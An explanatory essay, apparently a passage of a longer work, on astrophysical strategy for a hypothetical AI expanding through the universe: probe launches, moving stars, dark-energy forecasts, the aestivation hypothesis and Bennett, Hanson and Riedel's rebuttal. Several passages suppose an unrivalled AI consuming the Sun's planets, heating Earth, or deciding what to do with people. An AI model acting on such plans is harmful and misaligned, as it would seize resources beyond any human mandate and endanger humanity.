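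An AI could do its research before building the swarm, and this order matters for Earth. If it spent a million years improving its probes, it could leave Mercury intact and grow its industry slowly enough to keep Earth cool, losing 0.02% of the galaxies. For an AI with no rivals, the yearly loss is therefore a useful measure of what it would give up to spare Earth. But the AI might not keep its industry small, because the research itself might require enormous experiments or computers, whose heat would be just as dangerous as the heat from building probes.

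### Settling nearby stars first

More energy can also make a launch faster, and other stars have plenty of it. Sandberg considers two groups racing from the same solar system to a target 200 light-years away. The richer group uses 80% of the system's resources to launch at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources to launch again, it can arrive in 214 years.

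Over such a short distance, gathering energy for less than seven years leaves the poorer group with too little to win, and gathering for more than 40 gives its rival too long a head start. The example also assumes that settlers can use new resources at once. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that developing a new system would take about 40 years. That delay would wipe out the 26-year advantage here but would be trivial over millions of light-years.

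The richer group could use the same strategy. Sandberg's results about rivals concern who can claim territory first, but his argument for gathering energy nearby also holds for an AI with no rivals. The energy within reach grows with the cube of the distance settled, while the energy needed to launch a given number of probes grows only in proportion to their energy per kilogram, so a modest expansion is enough. By his estimate, launching probes with 100 million times as much energy as probes at 87% of light speed would require settling a region only 464 times as wide.

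In practice, dust and radiation would keep probes from going nearly that fast. Extra energy could instead go toward thicker shielding and more braking fuel. Settling the whole Milky Way first would take around 100,000 years at close to light speed. About 0.002% of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach in that time, so even a small improvement in the long-distance probes would make up for the loss.

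This could be good for Earth, because the solar system would need to supply only the first few replicators, and most of the heavy industry could grow around other stars. But an AI following this strategy might still use up the Sun's planets simply because they are the nearest source of material.

### Bringing stars and matter home

A probe may reach a distant galaxy but arrive too late to send its matter home. An AI that wants one large, connected civilization has to bring matter together before the expansion of the universe isolates each group of galaxies.

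Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes moving the stars. A civilization would spread outwards, surround each suitable star with solar collectors, and use the star's own light to drive it towards home. If all the energy collected over a time Δ*t* went into the star's motion, its speed would be

*v* = √(2*L*Δ*t*/*M*)

where *L* is the star's power output and *M* its mass. A star like the Sun would reach 1.2% of light speed after a billion years.

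The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars burn out on the way, and lighter ones are usually too dim to outrun the expansion. A civilization that started now and traveled at 10% of light speed could collect these stars from up to about 160 million light-years away. At 1% of light speed, the range would be about 65 million light-years. Hooper estimates that collecting at the higher speed would give the Local Group several thousand times as much starlight 30 billion years from now as it would otherwise have.

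The engine is the weak part of Hooper's proposal. Mirrors that reflect a star's light in one direction would accelerate the Sun to only 0.007% of light speed in a billion years. Hooper suggests throwing part of the star, or another star, backwards as propellant, but leaves the details to the advanced civilization. His figures assume that nearly all the energy goes into the star, which would require a lot of propellant because momentum is conserved. If a star throws away half its mass, at most half the energy can go into the remaining half. To get 99% of the energy into a star, the propellant would have to weigh 99 times as much as the star. He also assumes that the civilization catches each star at the start of its life, which matters most for heavier stars.

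Sandberg and colleagues set a more general limit by imagining perfect rockets that turn matter into light. Matter receding at half the speed of light would have to use at least 42% of its mass as fuel to cancel that motion, and more distant matter would have to use more. Across the reachable universe, at most 35% of the mass could be brought home. But matter keeps receding while a civilization travels to it, which reduces the limit to 7.7%, still about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster.

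Even this estimate is too high, because it ignores braking on arrival and part of the effect of the universe's accelerating expansion. If dark matter and thin gas can't serve as fuel, the yield falls by about another factor of 100. Sandberg and colleagues still expect that a civilization could add substantially to the mass of its home supercluster.

Whether a civilization should try to gather distant matter depends on what it values. Ord points out that an agent trying to maximize total computation can leave matter where it is and build computers there. Shipping the matter home would waste much of it. Gathering it makes more sense for a single project whose parts must stay in contact, but even then, moving to a large existing cluster might be easier. The Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away, already has around 1,000 galaxies.

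Gathering also uses a lot of energy early, while the universe is still warm, so it conflicts with saving energy for later. Gathering gives an AI no particular reason to disturb Earth, since gravity already holds the Sun in the Local Group.

### If dark energy is changing

All these deadlines assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. The DESI survey tests this by measuring a spacing between galaxies left by sound waves in the early universe. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) explains how this known length works as a ruler. Astronomers can work out how fast space was expanding at different times from how large the length appears at different distances.

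They describe dark energy by a number called *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. If *w* is exactly −1, the density never changes. If *w* is higher, dark energy thins out as space expands, and above −1/3 it can no longer cause acceleration. The DESI team fitted its data with a simple formula in which *w* changes steadily with the scale of space:

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

Here *w*₀ is the value of *w* today, and *w*ₐ sets how fast *w* changes. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports that the preference for a changing *w* is as weak as 2.8 standard deviations with some combinations of data.

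Cahill (2025), in *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger than a ΛCDM universe*, quotes one of the fits, with *w*₀ = −0.752 and *w*ₐ = −0.86. If the formula also holds in the future, dark energy will fall to 27% of its present density by the time cosmic distances double, and to 4% by the time they triple. The expansion would stop accelerating in about 5 or 6 billion years.

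*Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes that the kind of horizon that limits which galaxies probes can reach exists only in an accelerating universe. If the expansion stopped accelerating, that limit would disappear, and a delay would make probes arrive later without putting any galaxy permanently out of reach. Ord warns that resources would still not be unlimited, because matter may decay before probes reach it and other civilizations may already be there.

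The reward for waiting would shrink as well. After 500 billion years, an AI could erase only about 10 times as many bits per stored joule as it can now, instead of a trillion times as many. To get the trillionfold improvement, it would have to wait roughly 10^28 years.

These forecasts are fragile because the formula describes the past and may not hold in the future. *ΛCDM* (2025) calls the formula's behaviour surprising. Taken literally, it implies that dark energy appears suddenly and then vanishes, and that we live at just the right moment to see it. In a more extreme model that fits DESI's measurements, the acceleration has already ended. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) also challenges the standard account of acceleration, but *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) describes the evidence for acceleration as "iron-clad", provided that the universe is about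 the same everywhere on large scales.

Other models lead to different futures. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one of their models, the data favour a future change to negative vacuum energy at 93.8%. That change could make the universe collapse, but the percentage applies only within the model and isn't the probability of collapse.

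A patient AI could find out whether dark energy is fading before committing itself. If the standard forecast is right, it would lose 0.00002% of the reachable galaxies by spending 1,000 years on better measurements. If dark energy is fading, as the DESI fit suggests, the AI might lose none.

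## The aestivation hypothesis: gather now, compute later

If dark energy turns out to be constant, a patient AI has a reason to wait apart from better probes, because its stored energy will support more computing in a colder universe. Sandberg and colleagues describe a plan based on this idea, in which a civilization spreads as early and as widely as it can, does almost nothing for hundreds of billions of years, and uses its resources once space is cold. They call the waiting aestivation, the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer.

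The aestivation hypothesis is an attempt to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Under this hypothesis, early civilizations already control much of the universe, and we don't notice them because they are asleep. An AI from Earth might find it attractive to gather resources now and compute later, whether or not any aliens have done so.

### Dyson's sleepers

The idea of sleeping to save energy is older than the aestivation hypothesis. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could continue forever in an expanding universe with a finite supply of energy.

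Dyson first asked whether consciousness depends on the particular matter in a brain or only on how that matter is arranged. If it depends on the matter, life must stay warm and will eventually run out of energy. He assumed that only the arrangement counts, and that a mind copied into a body at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. Each moment of experience would add the same amount of entropy to the surroundings, which takes half as much energy at half the temperature.

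Colder life has trouble getting rid of its heat. A mind at temperature *T* has experiences at a rate proportional to *T*, and each uses energy proportional to *T*, so it produces heat at a rate proportional to *T*². But Dyson showed that the maximum rate at which a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can shed heat is proportional to *T*³. As *T* falls, this maximum shrinks faster than the mind's heat output, and below some temperature the radiator can't remove all the heat.

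Dyson's answer was for life to hibernate, sleeping part of the time while its radiators kept working. If its temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to *t*^−*p*, where *t* is the age of the universe, then total experience is proportional to the sum of *t*^−2*p* over all future time, and total energy use to the sum of *t*^−3*p*. When *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, experience grows without limit while energy use stays finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on the energy the Sun gives off in eight hours.

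Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), replied that Dyson's scheme can't work if dark energy is constant. In that case, a radiator can't cool below the horizon temperature unless something uses energy to refrigerate it. Each moment of experience therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store can support only a finite number of them. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as concluding that his scheme fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

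Krauss and Starkman also pointed out that a hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and any clock made from a finite number of particles will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. They argued that reversible computing wouldn't save the civilization either, because its memory is finite and it must eventually erase something to think anything new.

These arguments rule out living forever, but they still allow a very long sleep. Krauss and Starkman accept that a civilization could last more than 10^50 years, and a clock for aestivation has to last only about 10^12. Sandberg and colleagues would protect the clock with spare copies. They cite a result that a system which keeps adding backups, even at a slowly falling rate, has some chance of lasting indefinitely, at least until matter decays.

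The aestivators also sleep for a different reason than Dyson's beings, which hibernate repeatedly so that their radiators can shed the waste heat that has built up. The aestivators sleep only once, because computing will take less energy when they wake.

### Six assumptions

Sandberg and colleagues list what has to be true if sleeping aliens are to explain the empty sky:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
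2. They can spread over large regions and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

They consider the first two assumptions likely. Many planets are much older than Earth, and a head start of a billion years would be ample time to occupy a supercluster. If either assumption is false, there is a simpler reason why we see no other civilizations.

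The third assumption is that the civilization is a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker or a group that coordinates well enough to act as one. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that singletons may be common among old civilizations, because a civilization that can't stop its own members from misusing dangerous technology may not last long. They admit that this is hard to judge, as is the fourth assumption, which requires machines to guard the territory during the wait.

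The fifth is weaker than the explanation needs, since the explanation would fail if even one active civilization were building openly in a nearby galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a sleeping civilization would stop latecomers from wasting resources in its territory, so a single early one could keep a very large region free of visible construction.

For an AI deciding what to do with the solar system, the plan depends only on the second, third and fourth assumptions, which are that it can spread, stick to its plan and keep what it has taken. Whether another civilization did the same billions of years ago matters only because that civilization might object. So even strong evidence against sleeping aliens wouldn't show that an AI built on Earth would stay awake.

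### One joule at three temperatures

Erasing a bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy (the Landauer limit), so halving the temperature doubles the number of bits a joule can erase. At 3 K, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 3 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-23 joules per bit, which gives the first row of the table.

| Temperature of the surroundings | Bits one joule can erase | Gain over today | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
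| 3 K (today) | 3.5 × 10^22 | 1 | None |
| 10^-8 K (quantum errors take over) | 10^31 | 300 million | 340 billion years |
| 2.7 × 10^-30 K (horizon temperature) | 4 × 10^52 | 10^30 | 1.2 trillion years |

The last row gives the factor of 10^30 that the paper is known for. The horizon's faint radiation resembles that from the edge of a black hole, and its temperature is *ħH*/2π*k*, where *H* is the rate at which space expands and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. The temperature stays constant as long as *H* does. Krauss and Starkman explain that a civilization can't use this radiation as an energy source, because cooling a body enough to absorb it takes more energy than the body would gain from it.

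The middle row comes from how memory behaves. A stored bit is like a ball lying in one of two hollows with a hill between them. Heat can kick the ball over the hill, though less often in the cold. But quantum mechanics also lets the ball tunnel through the hill, and cooling doesn't prevent that. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that in a memory that uses the matter of a supercluster, tunnelling becomes the main source of errors at about 10^-8 K, and further cooling no longer makes the memory more reliable.

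Unlike the horizon temperature, this isn't a firm limit. Heavy bits tunnel much less than light ones, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that bits with about the mass of an atom would hardly tunnel at all. Even when tunnelling causes the errors, the minimum energy needed to correct each one still falls with temperature. They suggest 10^-8 K only as a point at which a civilization might reasonably start computing. The gain could be anywhere from 300 million to 10^30, depending on hardware that nobody knows how to build.

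Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the larger figure with Earth. Converted entirely to energy and used at the horizon temperature, Earth could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if converted today. The arithmetic is right, since the gain from waiting is a factor of 10^30 and the observable universe has about 10^28 times Earth's mass. At 10^-8 K, matching the universe's present-day computation would take the mass of 10^14 suns.

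Waiting multiplies the value of all other matter by the same factor as Earth's, so the comparison doesn't make Earth any more tempting to an AI. Earth is still only about 2 parts in 10^23 of a supercluster's mass.

### How long the cooling takes

Sandberg and colleagues say that the universe will reach 10^-8 K in about 270 billion years and the horizon temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. These dates are inconsistent. When space expands at a constant rate *H*, the background temperature falls by a factor of 2.718 over each period of 1/*H*. Cooling from 3 K to 10^-8 K takes 19.5 such periods, and cooling to the horizon temperature takes 69. The first date implies a period of 14 billion years, and the second implies 20 billion.

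In the standard model of cosmology, the period will settle at a little over 17 billion years, meaning that distances double every 12 billion years. The waits are then about 340 billion and 1.2 trillion years, as in the table. The correction doesn't change the argument, since the wait is still between 25 and 90 times the present age of the universe.

### Why the spending has to be slow

A civilization that wakes in the cold can easily spoil it with its own waste heat. Suppose that it fills a sphere of radius *r*, uses power *P*, and radiates as well as any object can. It will settle at the temperature

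*T* = [*P*/(4πσ*r*²) + *T*ₕ⁴]^(1/4)

where *T*ₕ is the horizon temperature and σ is the constant that relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates. For a sphere 163 million light-years in radius, about the size of a supercluster, one watt is enough to keep the temperature at 2.8 × 10^-11 K. That is ten billion billion times the horizon temperature.

The temperature therefore depends on the civilization's own power and rises as *P*^(1/4), unless *P* is almost zero. A stock of energy *E* is enough to erase *E*/(*kT* ln 2) bits, so the total number of erasures is proportional to *P*^(−1/4). If the civilization cuts its power by a factor of 10,000, it erases fewer bits per second, but its energy lasts 10,000 times as long, its temperature drops to a tenth, and it gets ten times as many erasures in total.

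Sandberg and colleagues work out three ways of using up the same supply of energy, about 1.8 × 10^62 joules. That much energy would require converting 2 × 10^45 kilograms of matter, roughly the mass of all the stars in a supercluster.

| Plan | Power | Working temperature | Duration | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 10^80 in the paper, 10^90 recalculated |
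| Run where quantum errors take over | 10^10 W | 10^-8 K | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^93 |
| Run close to the horizon temperature | about 10^-75 W | about 10^-30 K | about 10^130 years | 10^115 |

The figure of 10^80 looks like a mistake, because dividing the energy by *kT* ln 2 at the temperature they give for that plan yields about 2 × 10^90. The same calculation reproduces their other two totals.

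Time is a bigger problem for the second and third plans. Some theories of particle physics predict that protons, and with them all ordinary matter, eventually decay. Nobody has seen this happen, and experiments imply that it takes at least 10^34 years. But if protons decay on anything like that timescale, the second plan runs out of hardware long before it runs out of energy. The third is barely recognizable as computing, because the whole civilization would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit.

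If protons do decay, the first plan is the realistic one, and the gain is far below 10^30. At 7.6 × 10^-6 K, each joule erases about 400,000 times as many bits as it does today. The background will fall to that temperature in about 220 billion years, and after that the civilization's own heat keeps it warm. Sandberg and colleagues claim that one supercluster used late is worth far more than the rest of the reachable universe used early. With a gain of 400,000, the supercluster is still worth more, but only by a factor of about six.

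The size of the sphere is optimistic too. Sandberg and colleagues quote a rule for which structures survive the expansion of space, and by that rule a region this wide needs about 7.5 × 10^47 kilograms to hold together. They estimate that it contains 3.3 × 10^47, so its parts would drift apart unless someone pulled them closer. Pulling them closer would make the civilization smaller and therefore hotter. At a hundredth of the radius and the same power, its temperature would be ten times as high and it could perform a tenth as many erasures.

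Slowness also causes lesser difficulties. A message takes 326 million years to cross the sphere, so a civilization that thinks as one mind would think very slowly. This wouldn't matter to a civilization of many separate happy minds. Even the single mind could send about 10^25 messages from one side to the other in 10^34 years, and it wouldn't notice the delays because it would experience time at the pace of its own thoughts.

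### Why the wait ends, and why an early start gains little

If the universe kept cooling forever, a civilization would always do better to wait another year before using its stored energy. A perfectly patient one would therefore wait forever and get nothing, which Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". But the background stops cooling at the horizon temperature, and waiting any longer than that gains nothing. Most civilizations would stop waiting sooner, when the sky becomes colder than they could keep their computers while running them.

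Computing during the wait, instead of sleeping through it, would mostly be very inefficient. If a civilization used the same amount of energy every year during the 340 billion years of cooling to 10^-8 K, half of all its erasures would come in the last 12 billion years, and almost none in the first 100 billion.

A civilization that uses its energy slowly, though, also loses very little by starting early. If it spreads its energy evenly over 10^33 years, it uses only about 2 parts in 10^22 of the supply during the 220 billion years it would otherwise spend waiting. It could start today, running at 5.7 × 10^21 watts across an entire supercluster, which is 1/67,000 of the Sun's output. Keeping the power low matters far more than staying dormant. An AI that took the argument seriously might therefore never shut down completely, but from Earth it would be hard to distinguish from one that had.

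### Patience by pausing

Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons why a mature civilization might wait a trillion years, though few agents would. One is that it has largely "seen it all" and learns little by staying awake in the present era. Another is that, although it makes sense to discount future goods when people can invest today's goods and have more later, this is no reason to think that happiness matters less because it happens later.

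The aestivation hypothesis's most original argument for waiting is that a software mind can pause. Suppose an agent discounts a benefit by 1% for each year it experiences before receiving it. A reward a trillion years away is worth effectively nothing to the agent if it stays awake, but keeps its full value if the agent pauses, because it experiences none of the wait. Even a fairly impatient civilization might therefore choose to pause.

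Pausing helps an agent whose impatience depends on how much time it experiences. It would not help an AI whose goal gives less weight to later dates, because the reward would still arrive on the same date. The pause must also do little harm to anything else the agent cares about. The plan assumes good coordination partly because the members of a civilization have to agree to pause, since the impatient ones could otherwise use up everyone's stored resources while the rest slept.

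Pausing also does not reduce the risk of losing everything. Stored energy gains only about one part in 17 billion in value each year, so any larger yearly risk of total loss outweighs the benefit of waiting. At a risk of one in a billion a year, the chance of surviving for 340 billion years is about 1 in 10^148, which is far too small for a 300-million-fold gain to offset.

### Whether value comes from computing

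The cold helps an agent only if erasing bits is a large part of what it costs to produce whatever the agent values.

Sandberg and colleagues defend the link by arguing that creating and maintaining happy minds or knowledge takes information processing. Even if what matters is the action itself, any action that has an effect changes the state of the world, which is also a change of information. They conclude that processing and storage are reasonable measures of how much value an agent can create, whatever its goals.

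This shows that valuable activity involves processing information, but not that the processing uses most of the energy. An orchestra processes a lot of information during a concert, yet nearly all of the energy goes into heating and lighting the hall and keeping the players alive. Reducing the energy needed to erase information would barely reduce the total.

If a fraction *f* of the energy needed to produce something valuable today doesn't fall with temperature, the gain from waiting is at most a factor of 1/*f*, however cold the universe gets. If 1% of that energy is fixed, for example, an agent can gain at most a factor of 100. To gain a factor close to 10^30, it would have to reduce the fixed energy per unit of output to about 10^-30 of the total energy each unit takes today.

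Biological life is an extreme case because almost all of its energy use is fixed. A human body stays at about 310 K and uses around 100 watts, or about 2.5 × 10^11 joules over 80 years. It would need just as much in a trillion years' time. An AI that valued human lives as they are now would have no thermodynamic reason to postpone them, and it would lose sunlight and a working biosphere by doing so. The cold would give it a reason to wait only if it thought people could live equally well as software. Its answer to Dyson's question of whether consciousness depends on matter or on how matter is arranged would therefore affect what it did with people.

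Krauss and Starkman concede that consciousness may not be a kind of computation, but they find it hard to imagine a physical basis for consciousness that would avoid the same relation between energy and temperature. Sandberg and colleagues treat this as an open question in physics. Known limits restrict how much information a kilogram of matter can store and process, and they ask whether there could be a similar limit to how much value it can embody.

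### What astronomers should see

A sleeping civilization gives off hardly any heat, so astronomers have little chance of seeing it directly. But it would want its resources to last, so Sandberg and colleagues predict that astronomers should find it suppressing the natural processes that waste them. They assess which of these processes would be worth stopping.

"That is not dead which can eternal lie" suggests that a dormant civilization could leave the stars burning, since starlight carries away so little mass. Black holes are a larger loss, because about 2.5% of the material that forms stars ends up in black holes left by very heavy stars, where it can't be used to build anything. A civilization could prevent this by scattering dust into gas clouds, which would make them cool faster and break up into smaller stars. In a galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year, about a hundred-thousandth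 of a solar mass of dust a year would be enough. Astronomers would then see a galaxy without the usual bright blue-white stars.

Galaxies also lose gas in winds, though for large ones the loss is probably under 4%. Sandberg and colleagues consider wrapping a galaxy like the Milky Way in a graphene balloon, which would weigh 1.8 million times as much as the Sun. They conclude that it probably wouldn't be worth building.

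Collisions between galaxies throw out stars and gas as well. To avoid one, a civilization would have to change a galaxy's speed by 200 or 300 kilometres a second. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that even a perfect engine, with light as its exhaust, would consume 3.5% of the galaxy's mass. Most of a galaxy's mass is dark matter, so the engine would use up nearly all of the ordinary matter. The researchers conclude that a civilization that wanted ordinary matter wouldn't bother.

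Their estimate appears to be far too high. By the rocket equation, a velocity change of 250 kilometres a second would use up less than 0.1% of the galaxy's mass, or roughly 2% of its ordinary matter. A civilization might well accept that loss. Even at the lower figure, an engine that ran for a billion years would be hundreds of times brighter than the galaxy's stars combined. Astronomers have never seen such an engine, which is evidence against more kinds of aestivating civilization than the paper claims.

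No one has seen a civilization bringing galaxies together before the expansion of space separates them. Sandberg and colleagues infer that any aestivators near us either care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or don't mind if their outposts lose contact. In its introduction to an interview with Sandberg, 80,000 Hours says such aliens might have outposts everywhere that we wouldn't notice until we broke their rules. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that astronomers test the hypothesis by looking for galaxies that lose unusually little matter, and for clusters that are heavier than standard cosmology allows for their size.

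The hypothesis is weakest in explaining why a sleeping civilization would let anything go to waste. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post that announces Sandberg and colleagues' paper as "our" work, acknowledges that even a sleeping civilization should have machines gathering stray gas and keeping stars from drifting away. Readers discussing the paper online made the same point. The losses are small compared with a gain of 10^30, but still enormous in absolute terms. One reader asked why, if the losses are too small to be worth preventing, a sleeping civilization would stop a younger one from using the same resources.

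An agent with linear values has no good reason to let stars go to waste while it sleeps, because each star it saves is worth as much to it as the one before. A sleeper that gained very little from additional resources could ignore the waste. The untouched stars are therefore better evidence against sleepers with linear values than against sleepers in general.

The paper also draws on arguments about where observers should expect to find themselves. If aestivation works, nearly all the minds that ever exist will live in the far future. People who reason as if they were chosen at random from all possible observers should favour theories with many observers, including this one. If they instead reason as if they were chosen from the observers who actually exist, they should be surprised to be living so early, and may conclude that this populous future never comes. Philosophers disagree about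 which way of reasoning is right, so neither argument is strong evidence here.

### Colder places that exist already

A civilization might not have to wait for the sky to cool. Sandberg and colleagues mention in passing that very large black holes are already far colder than the background radiation and could absorb waste heat. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 K. At that temperature, a joule could in principle erase 5 × 10^16 times as many bits as it can at 3 K. But heat would flow into the black hole extremely slowly, because radiation that cold has wavelengths longer than the black hole is wide.

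They also note that a computer can erase information using a resource other than energy. A large collection of particles whose spins all point the same way can absorb the entropy, although aligning the spins takes work unless they are already aligned naturally. Both possibilities suggest that a computer needs somewhere to put its entropy, and that a cold sky is only one such place. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, go further and dispute the thermodynamic argument for waiting.

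## The objection that waiting gains nothing until everything is taken

Sandberg and colleagues assume that the disorder from erasing bits ends up in the background radiation, so they recommend waiting for that radiation to cool. Charles Bennett, a pioneer of the physics of computing, replies with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel that today's universe has many other places to put the disorder.

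The objection starts from the premise that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature outside. For example, a blank memory tape of a million zeros can take in a million random bits by swapping them one for one, and the swap works as well in a warm room as in deep space. If this is right, a civilization that already has negentropy gets no more from it by waiting.

### A model in which waiting pays

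Sandberg and colleagues never set out a detailed model, so Bennett and colleagues built one that gives the same result. It has four parts:

1. A memory tape starts as all zeros and fills up with random bits as the civilization's computers make errors.
2. A store of energy can do a great deal of work but can't absorb any noticeable amount of entropy.
3. A bath, meaning surroundings too large for the civilization to warm, stands in for the background radiation and cools over time.
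4. An erasing machine uses work from the store to move entropy from the tape to the bath.

The machine could be a box holding a single gas particle. A piston pushes the particle into the left half, which takes work and sends heat into the bath. The machine then swaps the particle's position with a bit on the tape. The bit now has a known value, "left", which counts as zero, and the particle is on the left or right at random. The piston pushes the particle back into the left half, and the cycle repeats.

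Erasing *N* random bits removes *Nk* ln 2 of entropy from the tape. Neither the store nor the machine can hold that entropy, so it has to go into the bath, and the store has to supply the Landauer minimum of *NkT* ln 2 in work. If the bath cools from 3 K to 0.003 K, the same store can erase 1,000 times as many bits, so Sandberg and colleagues are right in this model.

### Other places to put entropy

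The weak point in the argument for waiting is the energy store it assumes. Bennett and colleagues argue that few real resources resemble such a store, because the universe is full of matter that has not reached equilibrium and so can absorb more entropy.

Sandberg and colleagues mentioned aligned spins as one alternative to the sky as a place to dump entropy. Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping* quotes Sandberg, apparently under a misprinted name, as saying that waiting is best "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". Bennett and colleagues answer that ordinary matter can serve as such a sink.

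An engine running on the heat that flows from a litre of water at 350 K to another at 290 K can power the erasing machine, which puts the tape's entropy into the cooler litre. By the time both litres reach 320 K, the machine can have erased about 3.9 × 10^24 bits, whatever the temperature of the sky. Mixing the water would also have left it at 320 K, but with nothing erased.

The water still contains all its energy, and a civilization can use that heat when the sky is colder. Each bit erased now reduces the number it can erase later by exactly one, so using the temperature difference early doesn't change the total.

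Heat sent into the sky is different because the civilization can't get it back. The table shows what the civilization could do with the energy from fusing a kilogram of hydrogen, about 6.3 × 10^14 joules. The last column assumes it stops waiting when the background cools to 10^-8 K, which Sandberg and colleagues suggested as a reasonable starting point.

| What happens to the energy now | Bits erased now | Bits it can still erase later |
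|---|---|---|
| The civilization saves the fuel | 0 | 6.6 × 10^45 |
| It computes and keeps the heat in rock at 300 K | 2.2 × 10^35 | 6.6 × 10^45, less 2.2 × 10^35 |
| It computes and sends the heat into the sky at 3 K | 2.2 × 10^37 | 0 |

The second row is Bennett and colleagues' case. If a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, which is Bostrom's figure, and each operation erases one bit, then erasing 2.2 × 10^35 bits would keep a mind running for 70 billion years. This would reduce what the civilization could do later by one part in 30 billion.

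The table also shows that part of the aestivation argument survives, since almost all the erasures still come in the cold era. This is because matter at 300 K absorbs far less entropy per joule than a sky at 10^-8 K. Bennett and colleagues have shown that a civilization can be active today without giving up the later gain, but not that it can have a gain of 10^30 today. An AI that accepted their argument would start computing at once but would still store its heat for as long as it could.

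A perfectly patient and safe AI would then be indifferent about when to use this part of its budget. But even a slight preference for earlier benefits, or a slight risk of losing everything, would be enough to make an AI start using it.

### When everything is at one temperature

Eventually a civilization would use up all the differences within its own matter, leaving everything it controlled at a single temperature. The only difference left would be between that matter and the sky, and the civilization can then gain by waiting.

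Suppose the matter is at temperature *T*_R and has a constant heat capacity *C*, meaning that it gives up *C* joules for each degree it cools. An ideal engine runs on the heat flowing from the matter to the sky, which is at temperature *T*. The engine has to pass a fraction *T*/*T*_R of the heat on to the sky and can turn the rest into work. With a sky at 3 K, the share of heat that becomes work starts at 99% when the matter is at 300 K and falls to 50% by the time the matter has cooled to 6 K.

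Adding up the work until the matter is as cold as the sky, and dividing by the Landauer limit, gives the number of bits the civilization can erase:

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*))

The first two terms in the second bracket represent the heat that leaves the matter, and the logarithm represents the part that the engine must pass on to the sky. For matter at 300 K and a sky at 3 K, the bracket is 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4. For a sky at 0.003 K, it is 100,000 − 1 − 11.5, or about 99,987, so the colder sky allows about 1,060 times as many erasures.

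The formula isn't exact for real materials, because their heat capacity falls when they are very cold. But when the sky is far colder than the matter, the result depends almost entirely on how much heat the matter contains, and the number of erasures is still nearly proportional to 1/*T*.

### Why the greedy strategy loses

Bennett and colleagues compare a patient civilization, which waits for the sky to reach its final temperature, with a greedy one, which uses every temperature difference as soon as it appears. The greedy civilization runs its engine at 3 K and gets 94.4 units of erasures, where one unit is *C*/(*k* ln 2). This leaves its matter at 3 K as well. When the sky cools a little, the civilization runs the engine again.

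These later rounds yield very little. If the sky cools by a small amount Δ*T*, the next round yields about ½(Δ*T*/*T*)² units. Halving each temperature step doubles the number of rounds but quarters the yield of each, so the total yield halves.

| Strategy as the sky cools from 3 K to 0.003 K | First round | All later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, running again each time the sky's temperature halves | 94.4 | 3 |
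| Greedy, running again each time the sky cools by 1% | 94.4 | 0.03 |
| Patient, running once at 0.003 K | 99,987 | None |

A civilization that never let a temperature difference build up would get no usable energy after the first round, because its heat would drain into the sky across a gap too small to run an engine.

### Putting the background in a box

Bennett and colleagues then argue that a civilization could keep erasing bits even at this stage without losing the benefit of waiting. It would need only some inert material that insulates well.

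The civilization would build a large container, empty except for the background radiation already inside. This radiation is colder than the civilization's matter, so an engine can run between the two and move the tape's entropy into the container. The civilization keeps control of the heat, so it can still run an engine between that heat and a colder sky later. Once the container is as warm as the matter, the civilization can build another, and it can repeat this until it runs out of matter to build with.

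The boxes would have to be enormous. Trapped radiation at 3 K can absorb about 2 billion bits per cubic metre before its energy doubles and its temperature rises by 19%. A box the size of Earth could take in 2 × 10^30 bits, a fifth of the number that one joule could erase once the sky has cooled to 10^-8 K. So a civilization with these boxes wouldn't have to stop working, but it would still gain far more from a cold sky.

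A box also gains value as the universe cools. Radiation trapped today stays at 3 K while the sky outside gets colder, so it can eventually power a heat engine. An Earth-sized box holds about 66 megajoules of radiation, roughly the energy in two litres of petrol. That is very little for so large a structure, but the walls could still be reused afterwards.

### When waiting pays

By this argument, a civilization has no reason to delay until it meets two conditions:

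1. It controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from wasting negentropy, whether through processes inside it or by losing heat to the background.
2. It has used up the differences within that matter, so that everything is at one temperature. Bennett and colleagues call this a heat death apart from gravity, so they don't require the matter to have collapsed into black holes.

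An AI starting from the solar system would be far from meeting the first condition. Even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light would need about 40 billion years to get nine-tenths of the way to the edge of the reachable universe. An AI that used its resources slowly would take even longer to meet the second condition.

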